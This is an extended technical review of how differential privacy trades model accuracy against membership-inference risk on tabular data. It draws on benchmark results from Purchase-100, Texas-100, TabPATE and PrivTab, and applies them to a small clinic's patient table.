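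φ = [(AUC_u − AUC_d) / (AUC_u − 0.5)] ÷ [(acc_u − acc_d) / (acc_u − 1/C)]

The first bracket is the share of the attacker's advantage over random guessing that the defence removes, and the second is the share of the model's advantage over random guessing that it removes. If φ is above 1, the defence has removed a larger share of the attacker's advantage than of the model's.

Bernau and colleagues cap φ at 2 because the ratio grows without limit as the accuracy loss approaches zero and has no useful meaning if noise raises accuracy. The cap hides differences between good defences. A defence that reduces the attack to chance scores 2 whether the model loses 2% or 50% of its accuracy above the baseline.

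The Texas network had hidden layers of 512 and 128 units and was trained on 10,000 rows, with the 100 to 300 most common procedures as classes. The Purchase network had one hidden layer of 128 units and was trained on 8,000 rows, with 10 to 100 classes. One attacker saw only the model's outputs and trained shadow models with the same noise as the target model. The other also had the weights and knew half of the members, but this extra knowledge made a difference of only about 3 to 5%.

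On Texas, the attacker with the weights fell to chance at a central ε of 0.9 with 100 classes and 0.3 with 300 classes. In both cases φ was about 1.5, which means that when the attacker had lost all of its edge, the model had lost 1/1.5, or two thirds, of its own. A model that was 53% accurate without noise would be about 18% accurate with it. A φ of 1.5 counts as a favourable trade, but few clinics would publish a model with such low accuracy.

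The training results suggest that even more accuracy was lost at the lowest ε. With 300 classes and ε = 0.3, the private Texas network correctly classified 2% of its training rows, compared with 81% for the undefended network. A model that has lost nearly all its accuracy cannot have a φ much above 1, so the 1.5 must describe the settings with fewer classes or less noise.

Purchase-100 followed the same pattern. At ε = 0.3, the attack did no better than chance because the network had learned almost nothing and classified only 2% of its training rows correctly. Training accuracy was 14% at ε = 1.2, 27% at ε = 1.8 and 51% at ε = 4.1, compared with 99% without noise.

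#### Central and local noise on the same benchmarks

Bernau and colleagues also trained networks on locally randomised records. The attack fell to chance at a local ε of 6,382 on Texas and 60 on Purchase, compared with a central ε below 1 on both. Local and central privacy still gave similar accuracy at a given attack AUC. Local ε adds up over the columns, so 6,382 on Texas means an ε of 1 for each of 6,382 yes/no values, which flips 27% of them. An ε of 60 on Purchase means 0.1 for each of 600 values, which flips 47.5% of them and makes them nearly random.

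Neither kind of noise was better in every case. On Texas, central noise could lower the attack's AUC to levels between its undefended value and chance, while local noise offered only a narrow range. On Purchase with 10 or 20 classes, local noise gave better accuracy for the same protection. Local noise also suits an organisation that wants many models, which can randomise the table once and train on it repeatedly, whereas with central noise every new model trained on the same records adds to the total ε.

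### Four participants in a federation, 2022

In *federated learning*, participants train one model without pooling their records. Each trains on its own data and sends only updated weights to a server, which averages them and returns the result for another round. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, tested this setup with four participants who held equal shares of each benchmark.

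In their central version, the server clips each participant's whole update and adds Gaussian noise to the average. The unit of protection is therefore the participant, so neighbouring datasets differ by all of one hospital's data.

The attacker is one of the four participants and tries to learn which records the others used. A passive attacker only studies the averaged weights. An active attacker also changes its own weights to increase the loss on the target record. If another participant trained on that record, that participant's next update sharply reduces the loss again, and the attacker can see this in the next average.

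| | Purchase-100, undefended | Purchase-100, ε = 5.8 | Texas-100, undefended | Texas-100, ε = 5.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 84% | 70% | 56% | 45% |
| Passive attack accuracy | 65% | 53% | 62% | 54% |
| Active attack accuracy | 68% | 55% | 66% | 52% |

On Purchase-100, the model lost 14 of its 83 percentage points of accuracy above guessing, or 17%, while the passive attacker lost 80% of its advantage over guessing and the active attacker lost 72%. On Texas-100, the model lost 20% of its accuracy above guessing, while the passive attacker lost 67% of its advantage and the active attacker lost 88%. If φ were calculated from attack accuracy instead of AUC, it would be between 3.3 and 4.7 without the cap, and 2 in every case with it.

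Most of this protection came from the noise. Clipping the updates without adding noise lowered attack accuracy by at most one point. Clipping with too little noise for a meaningful ε lowered model accuracy on Purchase-100 by 10 points and attack accuracy by only 3. The noise at ε = 5.8 lowered model accuracy by 14 points and attack accuracy by 12 or 13.

These results are much better than those from 2019 and 2020, but they do not apply directly to a clinic that trains alone. A guarantee for a whole participant also covers each of its rows, but changing one row replaces the participant's update instead of removing it. If the ε of 5.8 covers adding or removing a participant, the formal ε for a row may be twice that, 11.6, with a larger δ.

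The high accuracy is also surprising, because with only four participants the noise must hide a quarter of the training data. Kuehne-Schlinkert (2026), in *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning*, reports that participant-level noise made training diverge in a federation of five industrial sites. A small federation may therefore lose more than 14 points of accuracy.

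Naseri and colleagues also tested what they call local differential privacy, in which each participant runs DP-SGD on its own records and shares the noisy result. Each participant is in effect applying central differential privacy to its own table, because individual records are not randomised before collection, and the guarantee protects rows. This setup is the better comparison for the clinic. At ε = 8.6, model accuracy was 65% on Purchase-100 and 48% on Texas-100, and attacks by other participants were right 54% to 58% of the time. Attacks by a malicious server that isolated one participant were still right 62% of the time on Purchase-100, down from 82% without noise.

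The ε values of 5.8 and 8.6 were chosen because they gave acceptable model accuracy, and the attacks were measured only afterwards. The low attack accuracy at these values applies only to the attacks tested. At ε = 5.8, the privacy guarantee alone would allow an attack accuracy of up to 99.7%.

### Runs from 2026

The most useful recent run for Texas-100 is a side experiment in Kuehne-Schlinkert's paper on detecting attackers inside a federation. He trained a network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units on 10,000 rows pooled in one place, using ordinary row-level DP-SGD at δ = 10⁻⁵. He tried three learning rates and two training lengths at each ε and kept the best. The attack uses each record's loss.

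| | Test accuracy | Attack AUC | φ before the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 53% | 0.79 | – |
| ε = 8 | 42% | 0.55 | 3.9 |
| ε = 1 | 21% | 0.52 | 1.5 |

Moving from no defence to ε = 8 removed 83% of the attacker's advantage over random guessing and 21% of the model's. Reducing ε from 8 to 1 lowered accuracy by another 21 points but lowered the attack's AUC by only 0.03. Judged by this attack alone, the extra protection was far too small to justify the lost accuracy.

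If each run behaves roughly like a single Gaussian release, the guarantee at ε = 8 corresponds to a μ of about 1.7 and caps the attack AUC at 0.88, which is above the 0.79 that the attack achieved with no defence. The protection measured at ε = 8 therefore depends on the attack used, and a stronger attack could find much more leakage. At ε = 1 the cap is about 0.57, so no attack on a model trained this way can come near the undefended AUC, at least while the guarantee for adding or removing a record is the relevant one.

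Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) attacked a five-layer network trained on Purchase in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, which studies how to prove to an outsider that a company added the noise it promised. They attacked honestly trained private models for comparison. One attack, which saves computing time by using shadow models that share some of their weights, had an AUC of 0.62 against the undefended network and 0.52 at both ε = 2 and ε = 4. The change between ε = 8 and ε = 1 on Texas was also small.

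The recent evidence on accuracy for Purchase is less precise. At ε = 2, the private network of Ge and colleagues was still far less accurate than the undefended one. A dishonest trainer who tampered with 50 of the training steps could recover only about 2.3 points of accuracy, which Ge and colleagues describe as small compared with the gap. The accuracy loss at ε = 2 is therefore well above 2.3 points, but this result does not show how large it is, so the older runs are still the best guide to the loss on Purchase-100 at ε between 2 and 10.

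The comparison below covers runs with row-level noise and an ε between 8 and 10. Accuracy loss is given as a share of the model's accuracy above random guessing.

| Run | Benchmark | ε | Undefended accuracy | Private accuracy | Share of edge lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayaraman and Evans, logistic regression | Purchase-100 | 10 | 69.5% | 50% | 28% |
| Naseri and colleagues, noise added by each participant | Purchase-100 | 8.6 | 84% | 65% | 23% |
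| Naseri and colleagues, noise added by each participant | Texas-100 | 8.6 | 56% | 48% | 15% |
| Kuehne-Schlinkert | Texas-100 | 8 | 53% | 42% | 21% |

These results show no sign that the accuracy loss on Texas-100 has fallen since 2022, or since 2020 at strong privacy. With 150 classes and ε = 1.1, the network that Bernau and colleagues trained classified 19% of its training rows correctly, while Kuehne-Schlinkert reached 21% on new rows with 100 classes and ε = 1. Training and test accuracy should be close at this level of noise because a model can barely memorise anything. On Purchase-100, the accuracy loss at ε near 10 fell a little between 2019 and 2022, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the change to better private training.

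The same difficulty appears outside tabular data. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, observe that private training still needs a fairly large ε for acceptable accuracy. On the image benchmark they cite, accuracy above 80% required an ε of about 8. They doubt that such a guarantee means much in the worst case, since e^8 is about 3,000.

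### Why the results differ

#### Different baselines

Comparing a private model with a weak undefended model understates the accuracy lost to noise. Jebreel and colleagues give 90% as the best published accuracy on Purchase-100. The private model that Naseri and colleagues trained at ε = 5.8 is 14 points below their own undefended model and 20 below the best one. The undefended logistic regression of 2019 reached 69.5%, about 20 points below the best. On Texas-100 the problem is smaller, because the best published accuracy is 57% and the undefended models reached 53% and 56%.

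Part of the gap in 2019 came from the number of columns. The undefended neural network of Jayaraman and Evans scored 60.5% with 100 products, while a similar network that Shokri and colleagues trained on 600 products scored 67%. More columns give the model more information, but they also add weights for the noise to disturb. A logistic regression has 10,100 weights with 100 products, 60,100 with all 600, and 617,100 on Texas-100. Kuehne-Schlinkert's Texas network has about 1.6 million. By the rough rule for model size, noise at ε = 8 should overwhelm any model with far more than about 28,000 weights on 10,000 rows. The Texas network still reached 42%, so the rule greatly overstates the effect of noise on large models.

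#### Few rows and many classes

With 10,000 rows and 100 classes, each class has about 100 examples on average, and the noise has to hide any one of them. Two-class tables are much easier. The survey by Jayaraman and Evans lists many private two-class models that worked well at ε of 1 or less, most of them trained on at least 20,000 rows. One neural network did so with only 254 rows, but its designers had replaced its non-linear functions with polynomials, which can limit what a network learns. The clinic's table also has two classes, but it does not have many rows.

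Researchers could also train on far more than 5% of Purchase-100, which none of these studies tried. At the same ε, a model trained on 100,000 rows would have a tenth as much noise in its average gradient as one trained on 10,000. The accuracy losses in these studies are therefore a fair guide for a company with 10,000 customers but probably far too high for one with 200,000.

#### Tuning

Jayaraman and Evans chose the regularisation strength that gave the undefended model its lowest test error, then used the same value for every private model, although noise usually requires stronger regularisation. They also used one learning rate and one batch size for every ε. These choices favour the undefended model, so some of the accuracy loss they reported in 2019 is due to poor settings.

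The noise required also depends on the number of passes through the data. Bernau and colleagues trained their private Texas networks for up to 1,000 passes, while Kuehne-Schlinkert used 20 or 40. All else equal, training for 1/25 as many steps requires about a fifth of the noise multiplier for the same guarantee. But Kuehne-Schlinkert also picked the best settings for each ε after seeing the results, and the stated ε covers the training but not that search.

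#### The stated ε

Studies use different privacy accountants, so their ε values are not directly comparable. *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* (2025) calculates ε in three ways for ordinary DP-SGD runs at δ = 10⁻⁵. For one run, the moments accountant gives ε = 17.80, a numerical accountant 15.86 and the central limit approximation 15.12. For a run on MovieLens, a table of film ratings, the same three calculations give 14.26, 4.53 and 10.61. The noise and the trained model are the same within each run, so the roughly threefold gap between the highest and lowest MovieLens values comes only from the accounting.

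The choice of δ has a smaller effect. Bernau and colleagues set δ to one over the number of training rows, which is 10⁻⁴ on Texas, while the other studies use 10⁻⁵. Gaussian noise that gives ε = 0.9 at δ = 10⁻⁴ gives ε of about 1.1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This difference would not change any conclusion here.

#### Weak and strong attacks

The 2019 study counted exposed members, the 2020 study reported AUC, and the 2022 study reported attack accuracy. None of them used the strongest current attacks, and an average such as AUC can fail to reveal that a few people are fully exposed.

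Ge and colleagues measured the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1%, using IMIA, an attack that trains copies of the model. It found 0.43% of members in the undefended Purchase network, 0.12% at ε = 2 and 0.08% at ε = 4. Blind guessing would find 0.1%, so the attack failed against both private models, and the lower figure at the weaker guarantee is just chance. But the undefended network also leaked very little. Du and colleagues, who designed IMIA, found between 9.5% and 16.6% of members of their own undefended Purchase network at the same false positive rate. The experiment by Ge and colleagues therefore cannot show whether noise at ε = 2 or 4 would protect a model that leaks as much as Du's.

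## Results on tables of a few hundred to a few thousand rows

The models in the Purchase-100 and Texas-100 experiments were trained on about 10,000 rows. The clinic has 400, and two studies from 2026 are much closer to its situation. Both start from a tabular foundation model, which suits small tables because it has already learned how columns tend to relate to labels from pretraining on millions of simulated tables.

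### Leakage from undefended foundation models

A foundation model such as TabPFN can leak membership even though its weights never change, because its predictions are more confident for patients whose rows and labels are in its input table.

In *TabPATE* (June 2026), LiRA with 128 shadow input tables reached an average AUC of 0.73 across five small tables. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (October 2026) reports similar averages on a maternal health table of 1,014 patients, 0.75 for TabPFN v3 and 0.77 for TabICL v2. A plain loss-threshold attack reached only 0.55 on the five tables, so a clinic that tested TabPFN with a simple attack could easily conclude that it hardly leaks.

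An attacker who can add rows to the table does far better. In the last two columns below, the attacker inserted 20 copies of the target's record with the wrong label.

| Table | LiRA: AUC | LiRA: TPR at 1% FPR | LiRA with inserted rows: AUC | LiRA with inserted rows: TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood Transfusion | 0.60 | 1.1% | 0.83 | 15.0% |
| German Credit | 0.66 | 4.7% | 1.00 | 99.8% |
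| Diabetes | 0.68 | 6.6% | 1.00 | 98.2% |
| KC1 | 0.75 | 10.0% | 0.96 | 67.0% |
| Vehicle | 0.98 | 64.3% | 1.00 | 96.8% |

If the neighbour is not in the clinic's table, the model is trained only on the wrong label for her record and predicts it with confidence. If she is in the table, her one correct row lowers that confidence, and the attacker uses the shadow tables to estimate by how much. The attacker must be able to add rows to the table, which a partner hospital that contributes records can do but an outsider querying a finished model cannot.

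The average TPR without inserted rows is 17.3% in this table, but *TabPATE* reports 9.9% for the same attack in its main results and does not explain the difference. Most of the 17.3% comes from Vehicle, which has more than two classes. The average on the other four datasets is 5.6%, which is a better guide for the clinic.

Having more rows does not reliably prevent membership inference. The attack's AUC was only 0.58 on Adult, which has 48,842 rows, but 0.71 on Electricity, which has 38,474.

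### Teachers that vote on invented patients

DP-SGD adds noise to weight updates, and a frozen model has none. *PATE*, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, adds the noise to labels instead. The TabPATE method adapts it to tabular foundation models, and for the clinic it would work like this:

1. Split the table into separate parts, so that each patient is in exactly one.
2. Give each part to its own copy of TabPFN as the input table. These copies are the *teachers*.
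3. Invent a patient by drawing every column at random from its known range.
4. Ask each teacher to label the invented patient, and count the votes.
5. Discard the invented patient if the teachers disagree too much. Otherwise add Gaussian noise to the counts and keep the label with the most noisy votes.
6. Repeat until the privacy budget runs out, then publish the invented patients with their labels.

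Anyone can then give the published rows to TabPFN as its input table. The predictions are post-processing, so they use no further privacy budget. The privacy guarantee holds because each real patient's data goes to only one teacher and so can change at most one vote on each invented patient.

On a small table, the clinic needs many teachers to keep the noise from changing the majority vote, but every extra teacher leaves fewer rows for the others. Suppose the clinic divides 614 patients among 30 teachers, about 20 each, and a typical vote is 25 to 5. One changed vote moves two counts by 1, so the sensitivity is √2. For 100 labels at ε = 10 (μ = 2), the noise on each count needs a standard deviation of 7 votes, and the majority label is chosen 98% of the time. At ε = 1 (μ = 0.27), the standard deviation is 52 and the majority label is chosen only 61% of the time. If the clinic asked for only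 ten labels at ε = 1, about 80% would match the majority, but ten rows are very few to learn from. This worst-case calculation leaves out the privacy budget for checking agreement in step 5.

Earlier versions of PATE needed real, unlabelled records from the same population for the teachers to label. A clinic is unlikely to have such records, which is the reason to generate synthetic ones. *TabPATE* uses one of these earlier versions, PromptPATE, as a baseline, with 30% of the training data set aside as its public records.

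Invented rows can miss the region where the real rows lie. On Wilt, a table with very unequal classes, uniformly drawn rows gave a balanced accuracy of 62% at ε = 10. Balanced accuracy rose to 88% when the method first used part of its privacy budget to estimate noisy means and variances for the columns, then drew rows to match.

### How much accuracy TabPATE kept

The utility tests cover five tables of 748 to 5,404 rows, with five random seeds each and δ = 10⁻⁵. Undefended TabPFN had an average balanced accuracy of 76.7%, or 26.7 points above chance. The last two columns show what share of those points each private method kept.

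| Method | Balanced accuracy, ε = 1 | Balanced accuracy, ε = 10 | Share kept, ε = 1 | Share kept, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPATE | 55.6% | 71.2% | 21% | 79% |
| PromptPATE, with public records | 61.3% | 68.6% | 42% | 70% |
| Teachers vote on each real query | 52.6% | 61.3% | 10% | 42% |
| Neural network trained with DP-SGD | 51.9% | 52.3% | 7% | 9% |

The averages and spreads reported for the DP-SGD network are identical to those for two unrelated baselines at both values of ε. One baseline generates a private synthetic table, and the other publishes noisy averages of groups of rows. The appendix gives per-table results for the synthetic data, which average close to the shared figures, but none for DP-SGD or the noisy averages. One set of numbers may have been copied into three rows, so the 52% is weak evidence about DP-SGD.

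The figures for TabPATE itself don't match the appendix either. These are its results by table when it draws rows only from the column ranges, which is the default setting:

| Table | Rows | Undefended | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood Transfusion | 748 | 65.0% | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| Diabetes | 768 | 72.7% | 73.5% | 75.7% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 67.2% | 54.3% | 56.5% |
| Wilt | 4,839 | 89.4% | 56.8% | 62.7% |
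| Phoneme | 5,404 | 88.0% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| Average | | 76.5% | 62.0% | 64.5% |

By these figures, TabPATE kept 45% of the points above chance at ε = 1 and 55% at ε = 10. A second set of results, apparently for the version that first estimates means and variances, averages 58.2% and 64.3% respectively. Taking the better version for each table gives 69.6% at ε = 10, which is still below the headline 71.2%. PromptPATE, which has access to public records, averages 68.0% at ε = 10, so the claim that TabPATE beats it depends on which figures are right.

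The variation between tables matters more to the clinic than the average. On Diabetes, the private model did slightly better than the undefended one, but its lead is within the spread between seeds. On Blood Transfusion and German Credit, it lost more than 60% of the points above chance even at ε = 10. These tables are about the same size as Diabetes, so row count would not have predicted these losses.

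Predicting a number was harder still than predicting a class. Across eight regression tables at ε = 10, the average error rose from 0.41 of the target's standard deviation to 0.76 with noisy means and variances, and to 0.81 without them. Always predicting the target's mean would give an error of 1.

### The majority-class trap

At ε = 1, the baselines with 51.9% balanced accuracy had a plain accuracy of 73.1%. Between ε = 10 and ε = 1, TabPATE's headline plain accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 77.2%, while its balanced accuracy fell from 71.2% to 55.6%. Plain accuracy alone therefore understates the accuracy lost under the stronger guarantee.

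German Credit is the extreme case. In the second set of TabPATE results, balanced accuracy on this table is exactly 50.0% for every seed at both ε = 1 and ε = 10, which is what a model scores when it gives everybody the same label.

Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues (2023) saw the same thing with images in *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-Shot Image Classification*, where they trained classifiers on 1,000 images from each of 19 datasets. On one of them, a set of retina scans, accuracy appeared not to depend on ε because the classifiers predicted the most common class at every privacy level.

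A model that has learned little also appears to be very well protected. *TabPATE* reports an attack on the defended model only for German Credit, where LiRA's AUC fell from about 0.76 to roughly chance at both ε = 1 and ε = 10. But the defended models had a balanced accuracy of only 50% to 57% on that table, so they had little information to leak. The better version scores about 1.6 at ε = 10 on the ratio φ from the previous section, calculated with balanced accuracy. The formal guarantee still holds, but this attack can't show how well the noise protects a private model that has learned something, as the Diabetes model did.

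A clinic can check whether plain accuracy is misleading by counting how many test patients the private model predicts will need a bed. If the count is zero or nearly zero, plain accuracy is not a useful measure of the model.

### A noisy summary instead of a table

The October 2026 study introduced PrivTab, a foundation model that compresses the whole table into a fixed number of noisy vectors and predicts from those. TabPATE instead publishes synthetic patient records.

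1. The model converts each patient's row, with its label, into a vector of 256 numbers. This step never looks at other patients.
2. Each of 128 summary vectors collects a contribution from every patient. The model scales the contribution so that its length is at most 1, then adds up all the contributions.
3. It adds Gaussian noise to the 128 sums.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 twice more, with the noisy summary from one round deciding what to collect in the next.
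5. To classify a new patient, the model uses only the noisy summaries.

Replacing one patient changes each sum by at most 2, so the 128 sums together change by at most 2√128, or about 23, in Euclidean distance. This limit is the same for 600 patients as for 60,000. Over three rounds at μ = 0.4, the noise on every coordinate has a standard deviation of 98. If all 614 patients in a small table pushed a sum in the same direction, they could add up to 614, well above the noise. A pattern shared by a tenth of them could reach only 61, while one shared by a tenth of 10,000 patients could reach 1,000. The model recovers some weaker patterns by combining many summaries, but rare ones are hard to detect in a small table.

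Pretraining on simulated tables also included this noise, so the model learned to predict from noisy summaries. A version pretrained without noise ranked lower at every privacy level. The noisiest pretraining tasks had μ = 0.16, so the results below for μ = 0.05 and 0.1 are for stronger noise than the model was trained on.

### Loss by privacy level and table size

The test covered 33 classification tables from TabArena, a public benchmark, with 748 to 78,053 rows. The baselines were the private logistic regression and small private network from the discussion of DP-SGD settings. This table shows the average change in AUC relative to an undefended logistic regression. The ε values are for δ = 10⁻⁵, and all guarantees are for the replacement of one record.

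| μ | ε | Private logistic regression | Private network | PrivTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.16 | −0.125 | −0.192 | −0.122 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | −0.093 | −0.148 | −0.077 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | −0.066 | −0.095 | −0.047 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | −0.047 | −0.051 | −0.026 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | −0.034 | −0.017 | −0.015 |
| 1.6 | 7.6 | −0.024 | +0.001 | −0.009 |

As with the weak baselines for Purchase-100, these figures understate the full cost of privacy. The benchmark has no undefended TabPFN for comparison.

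Averaging over all 33 tables also hides the effect of size. Grouping the published results by number of rows gives these average changes in AUC:

| | 748 to 1,054 rows (6 tables) | 1,353 to 9,822 rows (15 tables) | 10,000 rows or more (12 tables) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private logistic regression, μ = 0.1 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| Private network, μ = 0.1 | −0.22 | −0.21 | −0.03 |
| PrivTab, μ = 0.1 | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
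| Private logistic regression, μ = 0.4 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Private network, μ = 0.4 | −0.10 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| PrivTab, μ = 0.4 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.00 |

Above 10,000 rows, PrivTab loses almost nothing even at μ = 0.1. On the six smallest tables it loses 0.15, and the much simpler private logistic regression beats it at μ = 0.1 and about matches it at μ = 0.4. PrivTab's advantage is mostly on the mid-sized tables. Several of these have 60 or more columns, and logistic regression needs at least one weight for each, so noise harms it more than PrivTab.

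For the clinic, PrivTab and logistic regression are close on average AUC, but PrivTab is the better choice because its results vary less between runs and the clinic will train only once. On Diabetes at μ = 0.1, private logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.743 and PrivTab 0.703, against 0.820 without noise. The confidence intervals over ten splits imply that a single run typically lands about 0.11 from the average for logistic regression and 0.05 for PrivTab.

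The private logistic regression also gives poor probabilities. On Diabetes at μ = 0.4, it ranked patients well, but its average loss was 1.11, compared with 0.69 if every patient were given a 50% chance. PrivTab's loss was 0.51, slightly better than the 0.53 of the undefended logistic regression. If doctors will read the output as a risk percentage, the quality of the probabilities matters more than a small difference in AUC.

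PrivTab also fits faster. On Diabetes it took 13 milliseconds on a graphics processor, against about five minutes for the private logistic regression and a minute and a half for the network. That difference matters little to a single clinic, and the saving in privacy budget is more useful. PrivTab needs no tuning, while the baselines set aside half of μ for choosing a learning rate, which left about 87% of μ for the final training run.

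### Why DP-SGD looks better in one study than the other

Blood Transfusion, German Credit and Diabetes are the three tables used in both studies. At μ = 1.6, or ε of about 7.6, the private network in the October study had AUCs of 0.74, 0.71 and 0.83 on these tables, about the same as undefended logistic regression. In *TabPATE*, the DP-SGD network had an average balanced accuracy of 52.3% at ε = 10. At least one of these results must be unrepresentative of how DP-SGD performs on small tables.

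Some of the difference probably comes from the models. The June study applied DP-SGD to RealMLP, a neural network whose default settings were tuned without noise. The October study used small models tuned under noise, which should matter a great deal on 600 rows.

AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, while balanced accuracy also depends on the cut-off between "yes" and "no". Suppose a private model gives every blood donor a probability of returning between 5% and 45%, with higher probabilities for the likelier donors. With a cut-off of 50%, it labels all of them "no", so its balanced accuracy is 50%, but its AUC can still be 0.74. A clinic could correct such a model without using any privacy budget by moving the cut-off to a rate known from published statistics, such as the share of all HIV patients who need a bed in a given year.

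Differences in the privacy guarantee can't explain the gap. The October baselines had to meet a stricter guarantee at a given ε, because it covers replacing a record, whereas the June study's covers adding or removing one. The repeated row of figures in the June study may still explain the gap, and the October results are the better guide to DP-SGD on small tables.

### The cost of scaling the columns

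Before fitting, all the methods in the benchmark shifted and scaled each column using averages and standard deviations computed from the patients' real data, as if these were public, so the privacy guarantees do not cover this step. In a separate experiment on five tables, the October study included the step in a total privacy budget of μ = 0.4, using μ = 0.24 for noisy averages and variances and leaving μ = 0.32 for the prediction.

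| Table | Rows | PrivTab AUC, free scaling | PrivTab AUC, private scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.801 | 0.730 |
| Maternal health | 1,014 | 0.807 | 0.731 |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 0.880 | 0.878 |

The AUC didn't change on COMPAS (criminal records) or ACS Income (earnings). On the two small medical tables, private scaling lowered it by more than 0.07, compared with the 0.04 that PrivTab lost on small tables at this μ when scaling used none of the privacy budget.

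Diabetes has 8 columns and 614 training rows. After the method rescales every value to lie between 0 and 1, it adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 to each column's average and 0.02 to the average of its squared values. A column with a standard deviation of 0.15 has a variance of about 0.02, no larger than the noise. If the noisy variance is negative or nearly zero, the method sets the whole column to zero. For Bank marketing, the noise on each average is only about 0.001.

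Wide limits make this worse. For the maternal health table, the language model used public descriptions to suggest heart rate limits of 0 to 250, while the real values ran from 7 to 90. The data then filled only about a third of the range, which reduced the variance. Taking the limits from the real minimum and maximum raised the AUC from 0.731 to 0.789, but doing so is not private.

The experiment did not include scaling columns by the public limits alone, without estimating averages or variances. A clinic with a few hundred patients should try this scaling first, with limits as tight as medical knowledge allows.

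### Who bears the loss

When a differentially private model shifts towards predicting the majority class, it becomes less accurate for people in the smaller class. In the clinic, those are the patients who will need a bed, so a small fall in overall accuracy can mean that the model no longer identifies the patients it was meant to find.

The evidence on demographic groups is mixed. Earlier experiments on images and text found that people from under-represented groups tend to have larger gradients, so clipping reduces their influence more, as it did for the unusual tenth patient in the earlier example. The noise also harms them more.

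Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, object that those experiments usually simply added DP-SGD to the best undefended model, which made the private model much worse than necessary. They searched separately for the best private and the best undefended network on five tables often used in fairness research, including Adult and COMPAS. They compared groups defined by sex and race on how often the model predicts "yes", its false positive and false negative rates, and how often a "yes" is correct. The gaps between groups typically shrank or stayed negligible under DP-SGD.

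This is encouraging, but gaps can also shrink because a model predicts the majority class more often. A model that predicts "no" for everyone has the same "yes" rate and error rates in every group, so it would pass two of the three tests perfectly. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues picked the most accurate private models they could find, which makes a complete collapse unlikely, but a partial drift towards the majority class would also shrink the gaps. It would be better to check balanced accuracy within each group as well.

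All of their tables are larger than the clinic's, and the clinic could hardly repeat the check. A group that makes up 10% of its 154 test patients has about 15 members. At 80% accuracy, the standard error for that group is 10 percentage points, so only a very large disadvantage would show up in a single split.

### How many more rows privacy requires

The accuracy lost to noise can also be expressed as the number of extra records needed to make up for it. Tobaben and colleagues measured this for images by taking a large network pretrained on public pictures and adapting it to new tasks with 1 to 500 images per class. To match the accuracy of an undefended model with 5 images per class, the private model needed about 8 times as many (40 per class) at ε = 8 and about 32 times as many (160 per class) at ε = 1. These figures leave out the privacy lost in tuning, so the real multiples are probably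 somewhat higher.

The factors of 8 and 32 shouldn't be applied to a clinic's 400 patients, because they start from five images per class, an extreme case in which an undefended model is still improving quickly and a private one has learned almost nothing. The private models caught up faster when the new images resembled the pretraining pictures. With 100 images per class, a private model reached over 90% accuracy at ε = 1 on a ten-class benchmark of everyday objects. On photographs of house numbers, which look quite unlike the pretraining pictures, the private models were still well behind at 500 images per class.

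For tables, the best available indication is the grouping by size above. At μ = 0.1, PrivTab's loss was 0.15 on tables of around 900 rows and 0.01 on tables of 10,000 or more. This is only a rough guide because the tables differ in much more than size, but it suggests that a clinic wanting strong privacy with almost no loss needs thousands of patients, and so may have to pool records with other clinics.

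Training on more records also reduces membership leakage. Tobaben and colleagues attacked undefended image classifiers in which they had trained only the final layer. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 84.5% of the members with 10 training images per class and 20.6% with 100.

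## Checking what still leaks from a model trained with noise

The clinic now has a private model and a stated ε. If ε is 8, the guarantee rules out very little, so the patients' protection depends on what attackers can do in practice. An ε of 1 gives a strong guarantee if the software delivers it. The clinic can test the practical protection by attacking the finished model, and the stated ε by auditing the training procedure.

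### Shadow models need the same noise

LiRA infers whether a record was in the training data by comparing the target model's confidence on it with the confidence of shadow models trained with and without that record. Training with noise lowers a model's confidence on almost every record, so shadow models trained without noise give the attacker the wrong baseline.

For the patient with unusual blood counts, undefended shadow models averaged a score of 4.0 with her record and 1.5 without it. Suppose that privately trained models average 1.3 with her record and 0.8 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If she is a member, an attacker with undefended shadow models sees a score of about 1.3, computes a likelihood ratio of 0.03 and answers "non-member". The attacker gives the same answer if she is not a member, so the attack is right 50% of the time. An attacker whose shadow models were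 trained with the same level of noise can use the difference between 1.3 and 0.8, which is one standard deviation, and is right 69% of the time.

A clinic that reused its old shadow models would overestimate how much protection the noise gives. Each shadow model should repeat the whole private procedure, including the clipping norm, the noise multiplier, the number of steps and any private scaling or tuning. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows these settings, so the clinic can safely assume that the attacker does.

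This makes testing slow for some methods. At five minutes per private logistic regression, 256 shadow models take about 21 hours.

### An AUC of 0.5 at every ε

Bao and Bindschaedler ran four attacks, including a version of LiRA, on private image classifiers at ε = 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 8. They trained the classifiers on 30,000 images with three variants of DP-SGD. Every attack AUC was between 0.48 and 0.51.

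An AUC of 0.5 was inevitable at ε = 0.1, because no attack can be right more than 52.5% of the time. At ε = 8 the ceiling is 99.97%, so the same AUC shows only that these four attacks failed. In separate runs on the full training set, plain DP-SGD classified 32% of new images correctly at ε = 0.1 and 72% at ε = 8. The attacks did no better at ε = 8 despite this difference in how much the models had learned.

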